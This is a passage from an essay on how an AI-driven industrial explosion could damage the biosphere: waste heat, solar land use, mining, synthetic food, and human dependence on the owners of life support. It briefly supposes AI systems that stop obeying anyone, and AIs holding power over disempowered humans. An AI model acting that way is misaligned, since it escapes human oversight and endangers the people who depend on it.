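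A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and Balbi and Lingam use this to estimate the warming from waste heat:

$$\Delta T = T_0\left[\left(1 + \frac{Q}{F}\right)^{1/4} - 1\right]$$

$T_0$ is Earth's present average temperature of 288 K (15 °C), $Q$ is waste heat per square metre and $F$ is absorbed sunlight per square metre. If energy use rises a hundredfold, $Q$ is 4 watts, about the same as the extra heat that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap. The formula gives 1.2 °C of warming. Feedbacks would make the real figure higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. For doubled carbon dioxide, feedbacks raise the usual estimate to about 3 °C. If energy use rises a thousandfold, the formula gives 11 °C before feedbacks.

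A hundredfold rise takes 6.6 doublings and a thousandfold rise takes 10. How soon that happens depends on the growth rate:

| Growth in energy use | Years to 100 times today's use | Years to 1,000 times today's use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, about the average of the industrial era | 233 | 349 |
| Doubling every two years | 13 | 20 |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 | 10 |
| Doubling every year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings | 4.7 | 5.4 |

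The last three rows start from the point at which automated industry accounts for most energy use, so the slow early years that Binder describes must be added. They also assume that each unit of output needs as much energy as it does now. Better technology could reduce that amount, but exponential growth would soon offset the savings. If every machine used a tenth as much energy, an economy that doubles annually would offset the savings after 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years.

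Balbi and Lingam studied how long a civilisation could keep growing on a planet like Earth, and they identified three levels of warming. A rapid rise of 6 °C might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, according to models in which species die out after losing others they depend on. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At 42 °C, Earth would start to lose its water. By their formula, waste heat alone would cause these levels of warming if energy use reached about 500, 1,000 and 4,300 times today's. Energy use would have to double only about three times to go from the first level to the third.

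Balbi and Lingam find that even if energy use grows by just 1% a year, the planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth. Their very simple model treats the whole Earth as a single point and ignores feedbacks, and they think the true warming would probably be greater. The long-run conclusion doesn't require a better model, because an error of 50% in the warming shifts the date by less than the time energy use takes to double. The ecological threshold of 6 °C is much less certain, because nobody has observed an ecosystem go through such a rapid change.

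Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a discussion paper from the economics network IZA, applies similar physics to superintelligence. He supposes that it raises economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast, at 31.5%. Waste heat then brings the average surface temperature to 100 °C in 26 years by his calculation, or "approximately 30" in his text. The larger number is correct, because the calculation divides by 35% instead of 31.5%. But the boiling point of water is an odd limit to choose, because few wild mammals would survive until then. At the same growth rate, energy use passes a thousand times today's level after about 22 years.

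### The heat from AI today

Present-day AI is nowhere near this scale. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, or less than 0.3% of all human energy use, and much of it was not for AI. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

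The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% that year, while total electricity demand rose by 3%. In data centres that specialise in AI, it rose by 50%, according to Enlit World, an energy-industry outlet. If that continued, their demand would double every 20 months or so, about as fast as Binder's automated economy. Demand grew this fast even though the energy needed for each AI task was falling by at least a factor of ten a year, so efficiency is clearly not enough to keep total energy use down.

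Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, conclude that the heat from AI is already an emergency and warn that the planet will cross critical ecological thresholds within 6.5 years. They calculate that warming Earth by another 0.3 °C, to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, would take $1.42 \times 10^{23}$ joules. They get 6.5 years by dividing this by the $2.19 \times 10^{22}$ joules that Earth now gains each year.

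This calculation doesn't involve AI. The 6.5 years are a rough estimate of how long ordinary climate change will take to pass 1.5 °C. Earth is gaining heat mainly because of greenhouse gases, and Zhu and Zhu themselves call the heat from AI "currently a minor factor". The world's data centres give off about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ joules a year, roughly one part in 12,500 of the yearly gain. On their own, they would take 80,000 years to supply the heat for that 0.3 °C. The claim that the global ecosystem would then collapse irreversibly also needs far more evidence than a heat budget.

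In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) call the point at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C the "Kelvin Limit". They expect to reach it in 67 years at 15% growth a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, notes that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then. However, 67 years of 15% growth multiplies energy use by about 22,000, which is enough only if growth starts from roughly the whole world's energy use. If data centres alone grew at this rate from today's 55 gigawatts, they would need about a century to reach the limit. Hardly anyone expects them to grow that fast for that long, but an industrial explosion would be much faster and would start from a much larger base.

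The temperature formula gives only the level at which the planet would eventually settle. Zhu and Zhu's figures are more useful for working out how quickly it would respond. They imply that Earth needs about $4.76 \times 10^{23}$ joules to warm by one degree, mostly because the upper ocean takes so long to heat up. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would have warmed Earth by less than 2 °C by the time energy use reached a thousand times today's level. Getting most of the way to 11 °C would take roughly another decade at that level. This delay leaves some time to switch machines off, and unlike carbon dioxide, waste heat stops accumulating when they stop. But the delay also means that the warming so far would be a very poor guide to how much was coming.

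### Trading heat for land

The ground turns the sunlight it absorbs into heat anyway, so a solar panel on the ground adds much less heat than a nuclear or coal-fired power station. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. This slightly overstates the case for solar, because panels are usually darker than the surface they cover and absorb light that would otherwise go back to space. Balbi and Lingam estimate this extra heat by comparing the share of light that the planet reflects, about 30%, with the share that panels reflect.

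In the worst case, a perfectly black panel that turns 30% of sunlight into electricity adds about one joule of heat for every joule of electricity. A nuclear plant adds about three, two at the plant and one when somebody uses the electricity. The figure for solar power is probably well below one, because clouds do most of the reflecting and panels don't change them. A panel that replaces dark forest adds less heat than one on bright desert sand, so a planner who cared only about temperature might prefer to build on the forest.

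Solar power needs space instead. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), the researcher Carl Shulman imagines an economy that captures 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth. Capturing 5% would provide about a million watts for every person alive. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If machines became as efficient as biology, each person's share could power AI equal to 50,000 brains, or 10,000 human-sized robots. Davidson and Hadshar use the same 5% to estimate that Earth could support 100 trillion humanoid robots.

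The solar panels would cover so much area that Earth's carrying capacity for almost everything else would be very low. About 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere, so 5% is 8,700 TW. Averaged over day and night, seasons and weather, each square metre of ground receives roughly 185 watts. Panels with 30% efficiency, which is better than ordinary commercial panels, would turn that into about 55 watts of electricity.

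| Electricity supply | Panel area in million km² | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (today's total energy use) | 0.36 | About the size of Germany |
| 200 TW | 3.6 | Slightly larger than India |
| 2,000 TW | 36 | Larger than Africa |
| 8,700 TW (5% of incoming sunlight) | 157 | Larger than all land on Earth, which is 149 |

To get 5% of incoming sunlight as electricity, people would have to cover every forest, field, mountain and city with solar panels, plus some of the sea. To get 10%, they would have to cover more than 60% of the planet's surface. These areas include no gaps for maintenance and no room for the factories that use the power. If the 5% instead refers to the sunlight that hits the panels, they would cover less than a third of the land, but the machines would also get less than a third of the power.

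Covering all of Earth's land with solar panels would supply a little over 400 times today's energy use. This is close to the 500-fold increase at which waste heat from other energy sources might collapse biodiversity, so the choice between solar and nuclear power affects how ecosystems would be destroyed more than when. On ordinary growth forecasts, both limits are centuries away. Naudé, citing the physicist Tom Murphy, expects growth of 1.8% a year to require panels on every square metre of land in 250 to 300 years. If panel area started at the size of Germany and doubled every year, panels would cover all land in less than nine years, and half the land would still be uncovered a year before that.

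Much smaller economies could get their electricity without this sort of damage. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, enough for solar collectors to supply 25 times today's energy use. Deserts have their own plants and animals, but losing most of one desert would leave most of the biosphere intact. Collectors could also float on the oceans or orbit the planet.

### Mining, water and pollution

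Other industries could badly damage ecosystems well before solar panels or waste heat became the main problem. People now extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of minerals, fuels and plant matter a year. If that grew a thousandfold, it would equal stripping a layer about 25 centimetres thick from all the land on Earth every year. Actual mining would not be spread so evenly, because ores lie in particular places, and cheaper recycling would reduce the need for it. Still, even a hundredfold increase would put new pits, spoil heaps and access roads in many places that have none today.

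Economists have good reasons to doubt that shortages of materials would stop the growth. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy would barely slow down even if extraction became several times as expensive. Davidson and Hadshar add that machines can be made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, as the human body is. But the cheaper mining is relative to everything else, the less any shortage will restrain it, which puts anything living on top of an ore deposit at greater risk.

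Burning fossil fuels could destroy ecosystems fastest. According to Naudé, burning all of them would release at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon, warm the planet by 4 to 10 °C, and raise carbon to levels comparable to those behind the Permian-Triassic extinction 252 million years ago. This would take five centuries at today's rate of about 10 billion tonnes a year. It would take about 15 years if emissions doubled every two years, and between eight and nine if they doubled every year. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but coal and gas would last much longer. Solar power may well be cheaper by then, in which case most of the coal would stay in the ground.

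Industry also needs water, largely for cooling. If an economy with a hundred times today's energy use got rid of all its heat by evaporating fresh water, it would use up about two-thirds of the flow of all the world's rivers. Engineers could use seawater or air instead, at some extra cost, although discharging large volumes of hot seawater would kill much of the life along the coast.

Pollution is the hardest of these to predict because it depends on whether anyone pays to prevent it. Rich countries have cleaned up their air and rivers while their economies grew, and cheap robot labour would make filters and waste treatment cheaper. But those countries cleaned up mostly because people who breathed the air complained. Robots can work in air that would kill a person, so an automated industrial region might have no residents to complain.

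### What could slow growth

Binder thinks that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining work. He doesn't see this as much of an obstacle, since engineers would probably automate the remaining tasks in the meantime. But if those tasks turned out to be very hard to automate, the economy might pause at a size that most ecosystems could survive. At 20 times today's energy use, waste heat would warm the planet by about a quarter of a degree, and the solar panels would fit in the Sahara.

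Growth might also stop because people have enough. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that stopped at ten times would need solar panels on about 2% of Earth's land, and its waste heat would be almost undetectable. With careful siting of mines and factories, it could leave most wild places alone. But Binder expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting most of their output so that rivals don't overtake them, and after a tenfold increase, output would need only 6.6 more doublings to reach a thousand times today's level.

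Ordinary delays seem less important. Companies may take years to adopt new machines, factories take time to build, and Binder himself wrote in August 2026 that current AI systems were not close to doing all human cognitive work. Any of these could postpone an industrial explosion by years or decades, but none would make it smaller once it was under way.

Davidson and Hadshar say resource limits need more research, but guess that shortages won't stop growth, because they never have before. That record is fairly good evidence about economies that grow by 3% a year and have decades to find substitutes. It is weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year, and it doesn't apply to heat, which has no substitute. They accept in a footnote that Earth would become uninhabitable if people produced much more energy than the planet receives from the sun. Earth would become uninhabitable well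 below that level according to Balbi and Lingam's formula.

The remaining possibility is that people limit growth deliberately. Davidson and Hadshar stress that people may choose not to let growth go beyond a certain point, but Binder doubts that they could all keep to that choice. If one country banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and the country that allowed them would soon be vastly richer. Shulman suggests in his interview that a country like the United Arab Emirates might welcome the construction that larger countries refused.

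An industrial explosion could start in a small country but would soon outgrow it. If the Emirates used as much energy as the whole world does now, the waste heat would come to about 240 watts per square metre of the country, as much as Earth absorbs from the sun on average. Solar panels covering the whole country would supply only about a quarter of that energy. To grow further, the industry would need the sea or other countries' land. The governments that controlled them could refuse, but they might not be able to enforce the refusal against an economy that could already produce more weapons than they could.

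## What a mostly destroyed biosphere would mean for the survivors

If solar panels, mines and factories covered most of the land, the damage to the biosphere could look slight or nearly total depending on how it was measured. Total biomass is a poor measure of the damage because animals make up so little of it. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold 450 billion, bacteria about 70 billion and animals only 2 billion. If every animal died, total biomass would fall by only 0.4%. Even if everything else on land and in the sea died too, about 15% of the total would remain as microbes deep underground.

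The weight of wild mammals is closer to what most people have in mind. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts wild mammals at 5% of the weight of all mammals, humans at 36%, and livestock and pets at 59%. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. In the 1850s, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their animals. They now weigh about 60 million tonnes, as the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Protecting Our Planet* reports, while people and their animals weigh about 1,100 million, so the total weight of mammals has nearly tripled.

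These figures are rough. Santini and colleagues used local population densities to estimate that 158 wild species together weigh 55 million tonnes, more than twice the usual figure for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, reply that this total implies unreasonably large populations, and that ten species make up about 85% of the weight. Estimates for the time before humans are even less certain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who quote them largely ignore this uncertainty. Even 55 million tonnes is only about 5% of what people and their animals weigh.

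Counts of extinct species make the damage look much smaller. The total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, but biologists have recorded only about 2% of their species as extinct. A species can become too rare to fill its former role in an ecosystem long before it goes extinct.

Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026) gives the present extinction rate as 100 extinctions per million species per year, or about 1% of species a century. Palaeontologists usually define a mass extinction as the loss of at least three-quarters of species in a geologically short time. About that many disappeared along with the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and the Permian-Triassic extinction may have wiped out nine in ten marine species. At today's rate, losing three-quarters of species would take nearly 14,000 years. Losing that many in one century would require a rate about 140 times higher,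 which seems possible only if most habitats disappeared within decades.

### Why a planet of crops can look healthy

Net primary production is the plant matter that photosynthesis adds each year after the plants' own use, and it feeds almost all other life. Ecologists measure how much of it people take away from other species as the human appropriation of net primary production:

$$HANPP = NPP_{pot} - (NPP_{act} - H)$$

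$NPP_{pot}$ is what natural vegetation would produce on the land, $NPP_{act}$ is what the present vegetation produces, and $H$ is what people harvest or destroy in harvesting. Suppose farmers replace a forest that produces 100 units a year with wheat that produces 80, and take 60 of those. Plant growth has fallen by only 20%, but the amount left for other life has fallen by 80%. With enough fertiliser and water, the wheat might produce more than the forest did, but the field would still have one plant species instead of hundreds. Solar panels that shaded out every plant would raise the appropriation to 100% without any harvest.

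This measure and the extinction rate are the two indicators of "biosphere integrity" in the planetary boundaries framework, which sets estimated safe limits for nine environmental processes. *Planetary Health Check 2026*, the latest yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Globaïa, finds that people have crossed seven of the nine limits. It puts both biosphere indicators in its high-risk zone, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*.

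Published figures for the appropriation differ. The 2026 reading is 21%, although Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord*, a Swedish news report on the same assessment, says about a quarter. The Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) gives 30% for the year before, against a safe limit of 10% and a high-risk line of 20%. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) explains that each edition rescales its readings, so a figure can change because the science has changed. The drop from 30% to 21% does not mean that people cut their share by a third in one year.

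Whether ecosystems still work is harder to measure. Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025), in *Breaching planetary boundaries*, simulated the world's vegetation for every year since 1600 and combined the appropriation with a measure of how far people have disrupted each ecosystem. They found that 60% of the land is past its local safe limit and 38% is already at high risk of degradation. Neither figure includes the effects of animals. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* points out that animals carry nutrients and other organisms, compact soils and mix water as they move.

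| Measure | Today | A mark for "mostly destroyed" | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost | About 1% a century at the present rate | 75% | Species that survive only in tiny numbers |
| Weight of wild mammals | About 70% below the 1850s | 95% below the 1850s | Plants, insects and sea life |
| Plant growth that people take or prevent | 21% to 30% | 80% | How many species live on what remains |
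| Land at high risk of degradation | 38% | 90% | Losses in the sea |

Only the 75% mark has a precedent in the fossil record. The other three are round numbers. A world past all four would be mostly destroyed on any sensible reading. A planet covered mostly by crops could pass the first two while plants grew almost as well as ever. Its people could still eat what the soil produced, including wheat, rice and maize, which don't need insects to pollinate them. Their lives would be very different from those of people on a planet covered mostly by solar panels and factories.

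### Food from electricity

On a planet covered with solar panels and factories, machines would have to produce people's food. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy (a little under 2,100 kilocalories a day), so eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts (TW).

*Food without agriculture* (Davis, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) describes how to make dietary fats without farming. The raw materials can be hydrogen from water and carbon dioxide from air, which plants also use (Association of American Universities). Fats are a good place to start because their molecules are simple and, unlike many other food molecules, don't come in left-handed and right-handed versions. It also helps that soap and plastics makers already use similar chemistry. In a research brief on the paper, Davis estimates that fats made from natural gas with average American electricity would emit about 0.8 grams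 of carbon dioxide per kilocalorie, compared with 1 to 3 grams for farmed fats. Emissions would be close to zero if the carbon came from the air and the electricity from clean sources.

People can't live on synthetic butter alone, but some bacteria that grow on hydrogen and carbon dioxide are rich in protein. In a 2016 paper in *Science*, Chong Liu and colleagues reported a laboratory system that stored about half of the electrical energy it used in bacterial matter. A factory would be less efficient because it would also have to capture carbon dioxide, dry the bacteria and remove most of their nucleic acids, which cause gout in people who eat too much of them. An overall efficiency of 20% is an assumption, but probably not an unrealistic one for a mature industry.

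| Efficiency from electricity to food | Electricity to feed eight billion people |
|---|---|
| 50% (the laboratory result) | 1.6 TW |
| 20% | 4 TW |
| 10% | 8 TW |

At 20% efficiency, the food factories would use about 4 TW of electricity, slightly more than the 3.5 TW the world now generates on average. That would be a very heavy demand today but a small one in an economy that used a hundred times as much energy. Panels as good as those in the last section would need about 73,000 square kilometres to supply it, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland, whereas crops now take up around 15 million square kilometres. Food without farming could therefore spare a great deal of nature, or it could let people build over the farmland as well without going hungry.

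### Air

If the forests and plankton died, oxygen would run out extremely slowly, because the air holds far more of it than photosynthesis adds each year. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Photosynthesis releases a few hundred billion tonnes a year, and animals, microbes and fires use up almost exactly as much. If photosynthesis stopped and every plant on Earth burned or rotted, their 450 billion tonnes of carbon would combine with about 1,200 billion tonnes of oxygen, or 0.1% of the total. Oxygen's share of the air would fall from 20.95% to about 20.93%. Eight billion people use roughly 2.5 billion tonnes a year, so breathing alone would take nearly half a million years to use up the rest.

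Carbon dioxide is the main danger, because the air contains so little of it now. The same dead plants would add about 210 parts per million to today's 426 if none of the gas dissolved in the sea. People could breathe that air without trouble, but the planet would get much hotter.

Oxygen becomes an urgent problem only for people who have to live in sealed buildings, for example because industry has poisoned the air outside. The best-known attempt to live like this is Biosphere 2, a 1.27-hectare glass and steel structure in the Arizona desert. It held a small rainforest, a savanna, a desert, a marsh, an ocean with a coral reef, and a farm. Eight people sealed themselves inside in September 1991, intending to live for two years on what grew there, with energy supplied from outside.

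Over the first 16 months, the oxygen in their air fell from about 21% to about 14%, roughly equivalent to the air at 4,000 metres. The crew were exhausted and slept badly, and in January 1993 the managers pumped in oxygen. The main cause of the decline was the soil, which the builders had filled with compost to help plants grow. Microbes broke the compost down, using oxygen and releasing carbon dioxide. Much of that carbon dioxide was missing from the air, and Jeff Severinghaus and colleagues traced it to the concrete walls, which had absorbed it along with the oxygen it contained.

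The crew completed the two years but went hungry and lost weight. Joel Cohen and David Tilman, who reviewed the project in *Science* in 1996, reported that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species had died out, along with every pollinating insect. Ants and cockroaches did well. The structure had cost around $200 million, or $25 million per crew member, and failed to keep the crew supplied with enough breathable air.

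Closed systems might still work. A second crew lived in Biosphere 2 for about six months in 1994 without extra oxygen. A sealed city could also use machines that people had tested for years, instead of the miniature ecosystems Biosphere 2 relied on. In principle, it wouldn't need a separate oxygen supply, because making food from carbon dioxide and water releases about as much oxygen as people use to burn the food.

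A more durable lesson of Biosphere 2 is that in a small volume of air, an unnoticed design mistake can become dangerous within months. Biosphere 2 contained roughly 25 tonnes of air per person, compared with about 640,000 for the Earth. The crew could also take oxygen from a working planet outside, which the inhabitants of a sealed city on a ruined Earth would not have.

### Water, heat and disease

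Plants help make rain. Trees in the Amazon draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and it falls as rain further inland. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Wunderling and colleagues, listed in PIK's *Planetary Boundary Initiative Newsletter*, finds that because deforestation dries the Amazon, the forest would start to break down at a lower level of warming. NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* reports that scientists expect such a breakdown to affect food and water supplies as well as the climate.

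Survivors could desalinate seawater, which now takes about 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. If each person used 100 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing, eight billion people would need about 0.1 TW, plus the energy to pump the water inland. Watering today's irrigated fields with desalinated seawater would take around ten times as much. Supplying enough water would therefore be much harder in a world that had lost its rain but still farmed than in one that grew its food in tanks.

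Living things also hold the temperature down. Land and sea together have absorbed about half the carbon dioxide that people have emitted since industrialisation, according to Miljö & Utveckling, but the land's share has hardly grown since about 2000. Without plants, the land would stop absorbing carbon and start releasing it, and the resulting warming would add to any heat from the industry. Where the air gets hot and humid enough, sweat no longer cools the body and even healthy people die within hours. People there would have to live in cooled buildings. If cooling took 200 watts per person, which is only a guess and assumes good insulation, eight billion people would need 1.6 TW.

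The risk of new diseases could rise or fall. With fewer wild animals, fewer hosts could pass new diseases to people. But people and livestock already make up most of the weight of mammals, so plenty of hosts would remain. *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses* lists other pressures that would be common on a heavily industrial planet: crowded cities in poor condition, pollution that may weaken immune systems, and fast transport that carries pathogens around the world. Food factories would add another risk. If most people ate one strain of bacteria, a virus that killed it could cause a famine, so a careful planner would keep many strains in separate factories.

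### Dependence on the owners of life support

Food would take 4 TW, water 0.1 TW and cooling 1.6 TW, a total of just under 6 TW, which is less than a third of the energy people use now. In an economy a hundred times as large, it would be about 0.3% of all energy use. Owners who cared even slightly about other people might then keep everyone alive, as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts AIs will do.

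The owners would lose very little by cutting off the people who depend on them, since nobody would need those people's work and they would have nothing to withhold in return. A threat to cut them off would therefore be easy to believe, and the owners might seldom have to carry it out.

Being able to grow food has never guaranteed people's safety. In the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933, millions of people starved, many of them on some of the best farmland in the world, because the state seized their grain. But the state needed a great many officials and armed men to search the villages, and peasants could hide some of what they grew. If a village got its food by pipe or delivery van, whoever controlled the supply could cut it off without searching anyone's home. An owner with a meter on every building could also cut off one street, or one family that had organised a protest, whereas a drought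 hits everyone in a valley.

City dwellers already depend on pumps, power stations and lorries that they don't own. This hasn't let the water company control them, because courts and elected governments oversee it, its staff could refuse an order to let people die of thirst, and residents can move elsewhere. All of these protections could disappear if a few people controlled the government and the machines ran themselves. The loss of the biosphere would also take away people's chance to leave and grow their own food.

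The technology alone would not make survivors dependent on the owners. If electricity were converted into food at 20% efficiency, feeding one person would take 500 watts, which about 9 square metres of good solar panels could supply. A village could in principle own its panels, tanks and desalination plant, and be harder to starve than most towns are today. It would still need spare parts, minerals such as phosphorus, software that no outsider could switch off, and a right to the land under the panels. If the owners kept control of any of these, the village would be independent only as long as its stores lasted.

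### When most people would die

On a mostly dead planet, most people could survive only if machines were able to replace what nature no longer supplied and the people who controlled the machines were willing to provide it. The danger could be greatest during the transition from natural to machine supply, even if the machines could eventually support everyone comfortably.

Suppose harvests cover everything people eat, then fall each year by a tenth of their starting level. Food factories begin by supplying 1% of what people need and double their output every year. In year four, harvests supply 60% and factories 16%, so food for nearly two billion people is missing. By year six, the two together supply 104%. People could probably get through the shortage if they shared, since about a third of crop calories now go to animals and people could eat much of that grain themselves. If a few people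 decided who ate, nearly two billion might die, even though there would be enough food for everyone two years later.

Once the biosphere is mostly destroyed, the risk to survivors depends on how quickly a failure in the systems they rely on would kill them. People can live for weeks without food, so a broken food factory leaves time for repairs or for deliveries from elsewhere. Without water they have days. Where the outdoors is lethally hot, they may have only hours without cooling, and in a sealed room full of poison gas they have minutes. The outcome is therefore much more fragile once people can't go outside, because a power cut that today would only spoil frozen food could kill the population of a city.

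Owners who let everyone else die would normally keep themselves alive, so human extinction would require every life-support system to fail, including the owners' own. A war between rival owners could cause this, as could a fault in software that all the systems share, or AI systems that stopped obeying anyone.

A damaged biosphere makes such a failure worse because it leaves people less able to live without machines. About a billion people lived on Earth in 1800 without electricity or synthetic fertiliser. If every machine stopped on a planet with good soil and a steady climate, hundreds of millions might therefore survive the resulting famine. If the soil had gone or the climate had become lethal, there might be no survivors. Working farms, wild seed and a few regions where people can live outdoors would thus be worth far more to the survivors than the food they supplied in an ordinary year.

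## Whether concentrated power leads to ecological destruction

People who would suffer from environmental damage can often prevent it by voting, suing, protesting or refusing to sell their land. If a few people held nearly all the power, nobody else could stop them in these ways, so they would probably do more damage. *Inequality as a Cause of Environmental Degradation* (Boyce, 1994) argues for the general hypothesis that the damage an activity does depends on the balance of power between the winners, who gain from it overall, and the losers, who are harmed by it. In the paper's example, two people share an office, and one enjoys cigars while the other hates smoke. There will probably be more smoke if the smoker is the boss than if the smoker is the secretary.

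### Counting people by their power

In a cost-benefit analysis, economists add up everybody's gains and losses and recommend a project if the total is positive. Boyce thinks that in real decisions people count in proportion to their power. Torras and Boyce (1998), in *Income, inequality, and pollution*, write this as a society that maximises

$$\sum_i p_i b_i$$

where $b_i$ is what person $i$ gains or loses and $p_i$ is that person's power. If everyone has equal power, this gives the same answer as a cost-benefit analysis.

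Suppose a factory would be worth 10 to its owner and would cost each of 100 neighbours 1. If everybody counts equally, the total is 10 − 100 = −90, and the factory doesn't go ahead. If the owner holds 95% of the power and the neighbours share the other 5%, the weighted total is

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 1 = 9.45$$

and the owner builds it. In fact the owner needs only a little over 9% of the power to get this factory. Any power beyond that makes no difference here, but it would allow the owner to build much worse things. With 95%, the owner could go ahead with a factory worth 10 even if it cost each neighbour nearly 190, or almost 19,000 in total.

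Power is hard to measure separately from the decisions it is supposed to explain. Boyce infers it from those decisions. If a society lets pollution rise until the last unit harms the losers four times as much as it benefits the winners, he concludes that the winners are four times as powerful. He admits that this is circular, but the theory is still testable because it predicts that the same kinds of people will lose repeatedly.

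The formula also counts only what people gain and lose. Boyce deliberately leaves aside the view that animals, plants or ecosystems matter for their own sake.

### Rulers who like forests

By the same arithmetic, concentrated power can save a forest. Suppose that if it were cleared, each of 100 neighbours would gain 1 and the owner, who loves the place, would lose 10. With equal power the total is +90 and the neighbours clear it. If the owner has 95% of the power, the weighted total is −9.45 and the forest stays. Boyce saw a grim case of powerful people's preferences prevailing in Dhaka in 1975, when the government of Bangladesh bulldozed shantytowns, loaded the residents into military trucks and called it "beautification". He thinks the homes were probably worth more to the people living in them than a tidier view was to the rich people driving past.

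Scruggs (1998), in *Political and Economic-Inequality and the Environment*, develops this possibility into a criticism of Boyce. Using formal versions of Boyce's argument, he shows that greater equality does not necessarily reduce environmental damage, and that greater inequality reduces it under some plausible conditions. The result depends mainly on what different groups want and on the rules for making decisions from their preferences.

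Two authoritarian rulers from the same period had opposite records on logging. Boyce describes how, during Ferdinand Marcos's two decades in power in the Philippines, loggers felled the hardwood forests so quickly that little was left within reach by the early 1980s, and timber export revenue collapsed. Joaquín Balaguer, president of the Dominican Republic for most of the years between 1966 and 1996, closed sawmills and used the army to keep loggers out of the forests, according to Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005).

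Some people have gone further and argued that the rich are the natural protectors of the environment, because a clean environment is a luxury that poor people can't afford to care about. In the World Inequality Lab lecture *Inequality and the Environment* (2024), Boyce recalls that this attitude was common 30 or 40 years earlier and compares it to the "white man's burden".

Boyce gives three reasons to think that cases like Dhaka don't cancel out the others. Powerful people usually gain from environmental damage, since they own most of the businesses and buy most of the products. The harm also rises steeply as the destruction continues, because the last part of a forest is worth more than the first. And too much protection is easier to correct than too little, because a later government can still clear a protected forest but can't bring back an extinct species.

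This last reason is a serious problem for anyone who hopes for a ruler with good taste. If each ruler has a 20% chance of clearing the land, the land has an 11% chance of surviving ten rulers. A single ruler who never died or lost power would avoid succession, but could still change their mind.

Boyce also expects inequality to make rulers impatient. A dictator whose people might overthrow him has good reason to sell the country's timber quickly and keep the money in Switzerland, which fits what Marcos and his associates did. If this were the main reason autocrats destroy forests, a ruler with a loyal robot army would be less destructive, because nobody could take the forest from him.

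Even a secure ruler may destroy forests, however, if machines earn much more. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that the sole owner of a whale population can make more money by killing every whale and investing the proceeds, if whales breed slowly compared with the return on other investments and the last ones are cheap to catch. An industrial explosion would make the difference in returns extreme. Suppose a forest contains timber worth 100 and grows by 3% a year. After ten years, it is worth 134. If the owner instead fells it at the start and puts the money into machines that double every year, the owner has about 102,000. A patient and perfectly secure ruler would therefore fell the forest immediately unless they valued it as more than an asset.

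### Comparisons between countries

Torras and Boyce tested the hypothesis on seven measures of air and water quality. For air, they used readings of sulphur dioxide, smoke and heavier particles from cities in up to 42 countries. For water, they used readings of oxygen and faecal bacteria from up to 287 monitoring stations in 58 countries. All these readings date from 1977 to 1991. The other two measures were the share of each country's people with safe water and the share with sanitation. Nobody measures inequality of power directly, so they used income inequality, literacy, and a 12-point scale of political rights and civil liberties as proxies.

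In countries with incomes below $5,000 a head, more rights were associated with less pollution on all five measures. Each extra point on the rights scale was associated with about 5 micrograms less sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of air, a large difference given the average of 33. Literacy was also a fairly good predictor of lower pollution. The results for income inequality were mixed. The more unequal of the poorer countries had more sulphur dioxide and smoke, but fewer heavy particles and more oxygen in their rivers. Torras and Boyce suspect that the income data were unreliable.

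This supports the idea that people who can read and speak freely get cleaner air. But the study has only one value for literacy and one for rights per country, from 1992 and 1995, after all the pollution readings were taken, so it can't show whether air gets cleaner when a country becomes freer. Literate countries may also have more competent governments, which could explain their cleaner air. The results may not apply to species loss, which gives most people less reason to complain than smoke does.

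Boyce, Klemer and colleagues (1999) found a similar pattern among US states. States where power was distributed more unequally had weaker environmental policies, and weaker policies were associated with more environmental damage and worse public health.

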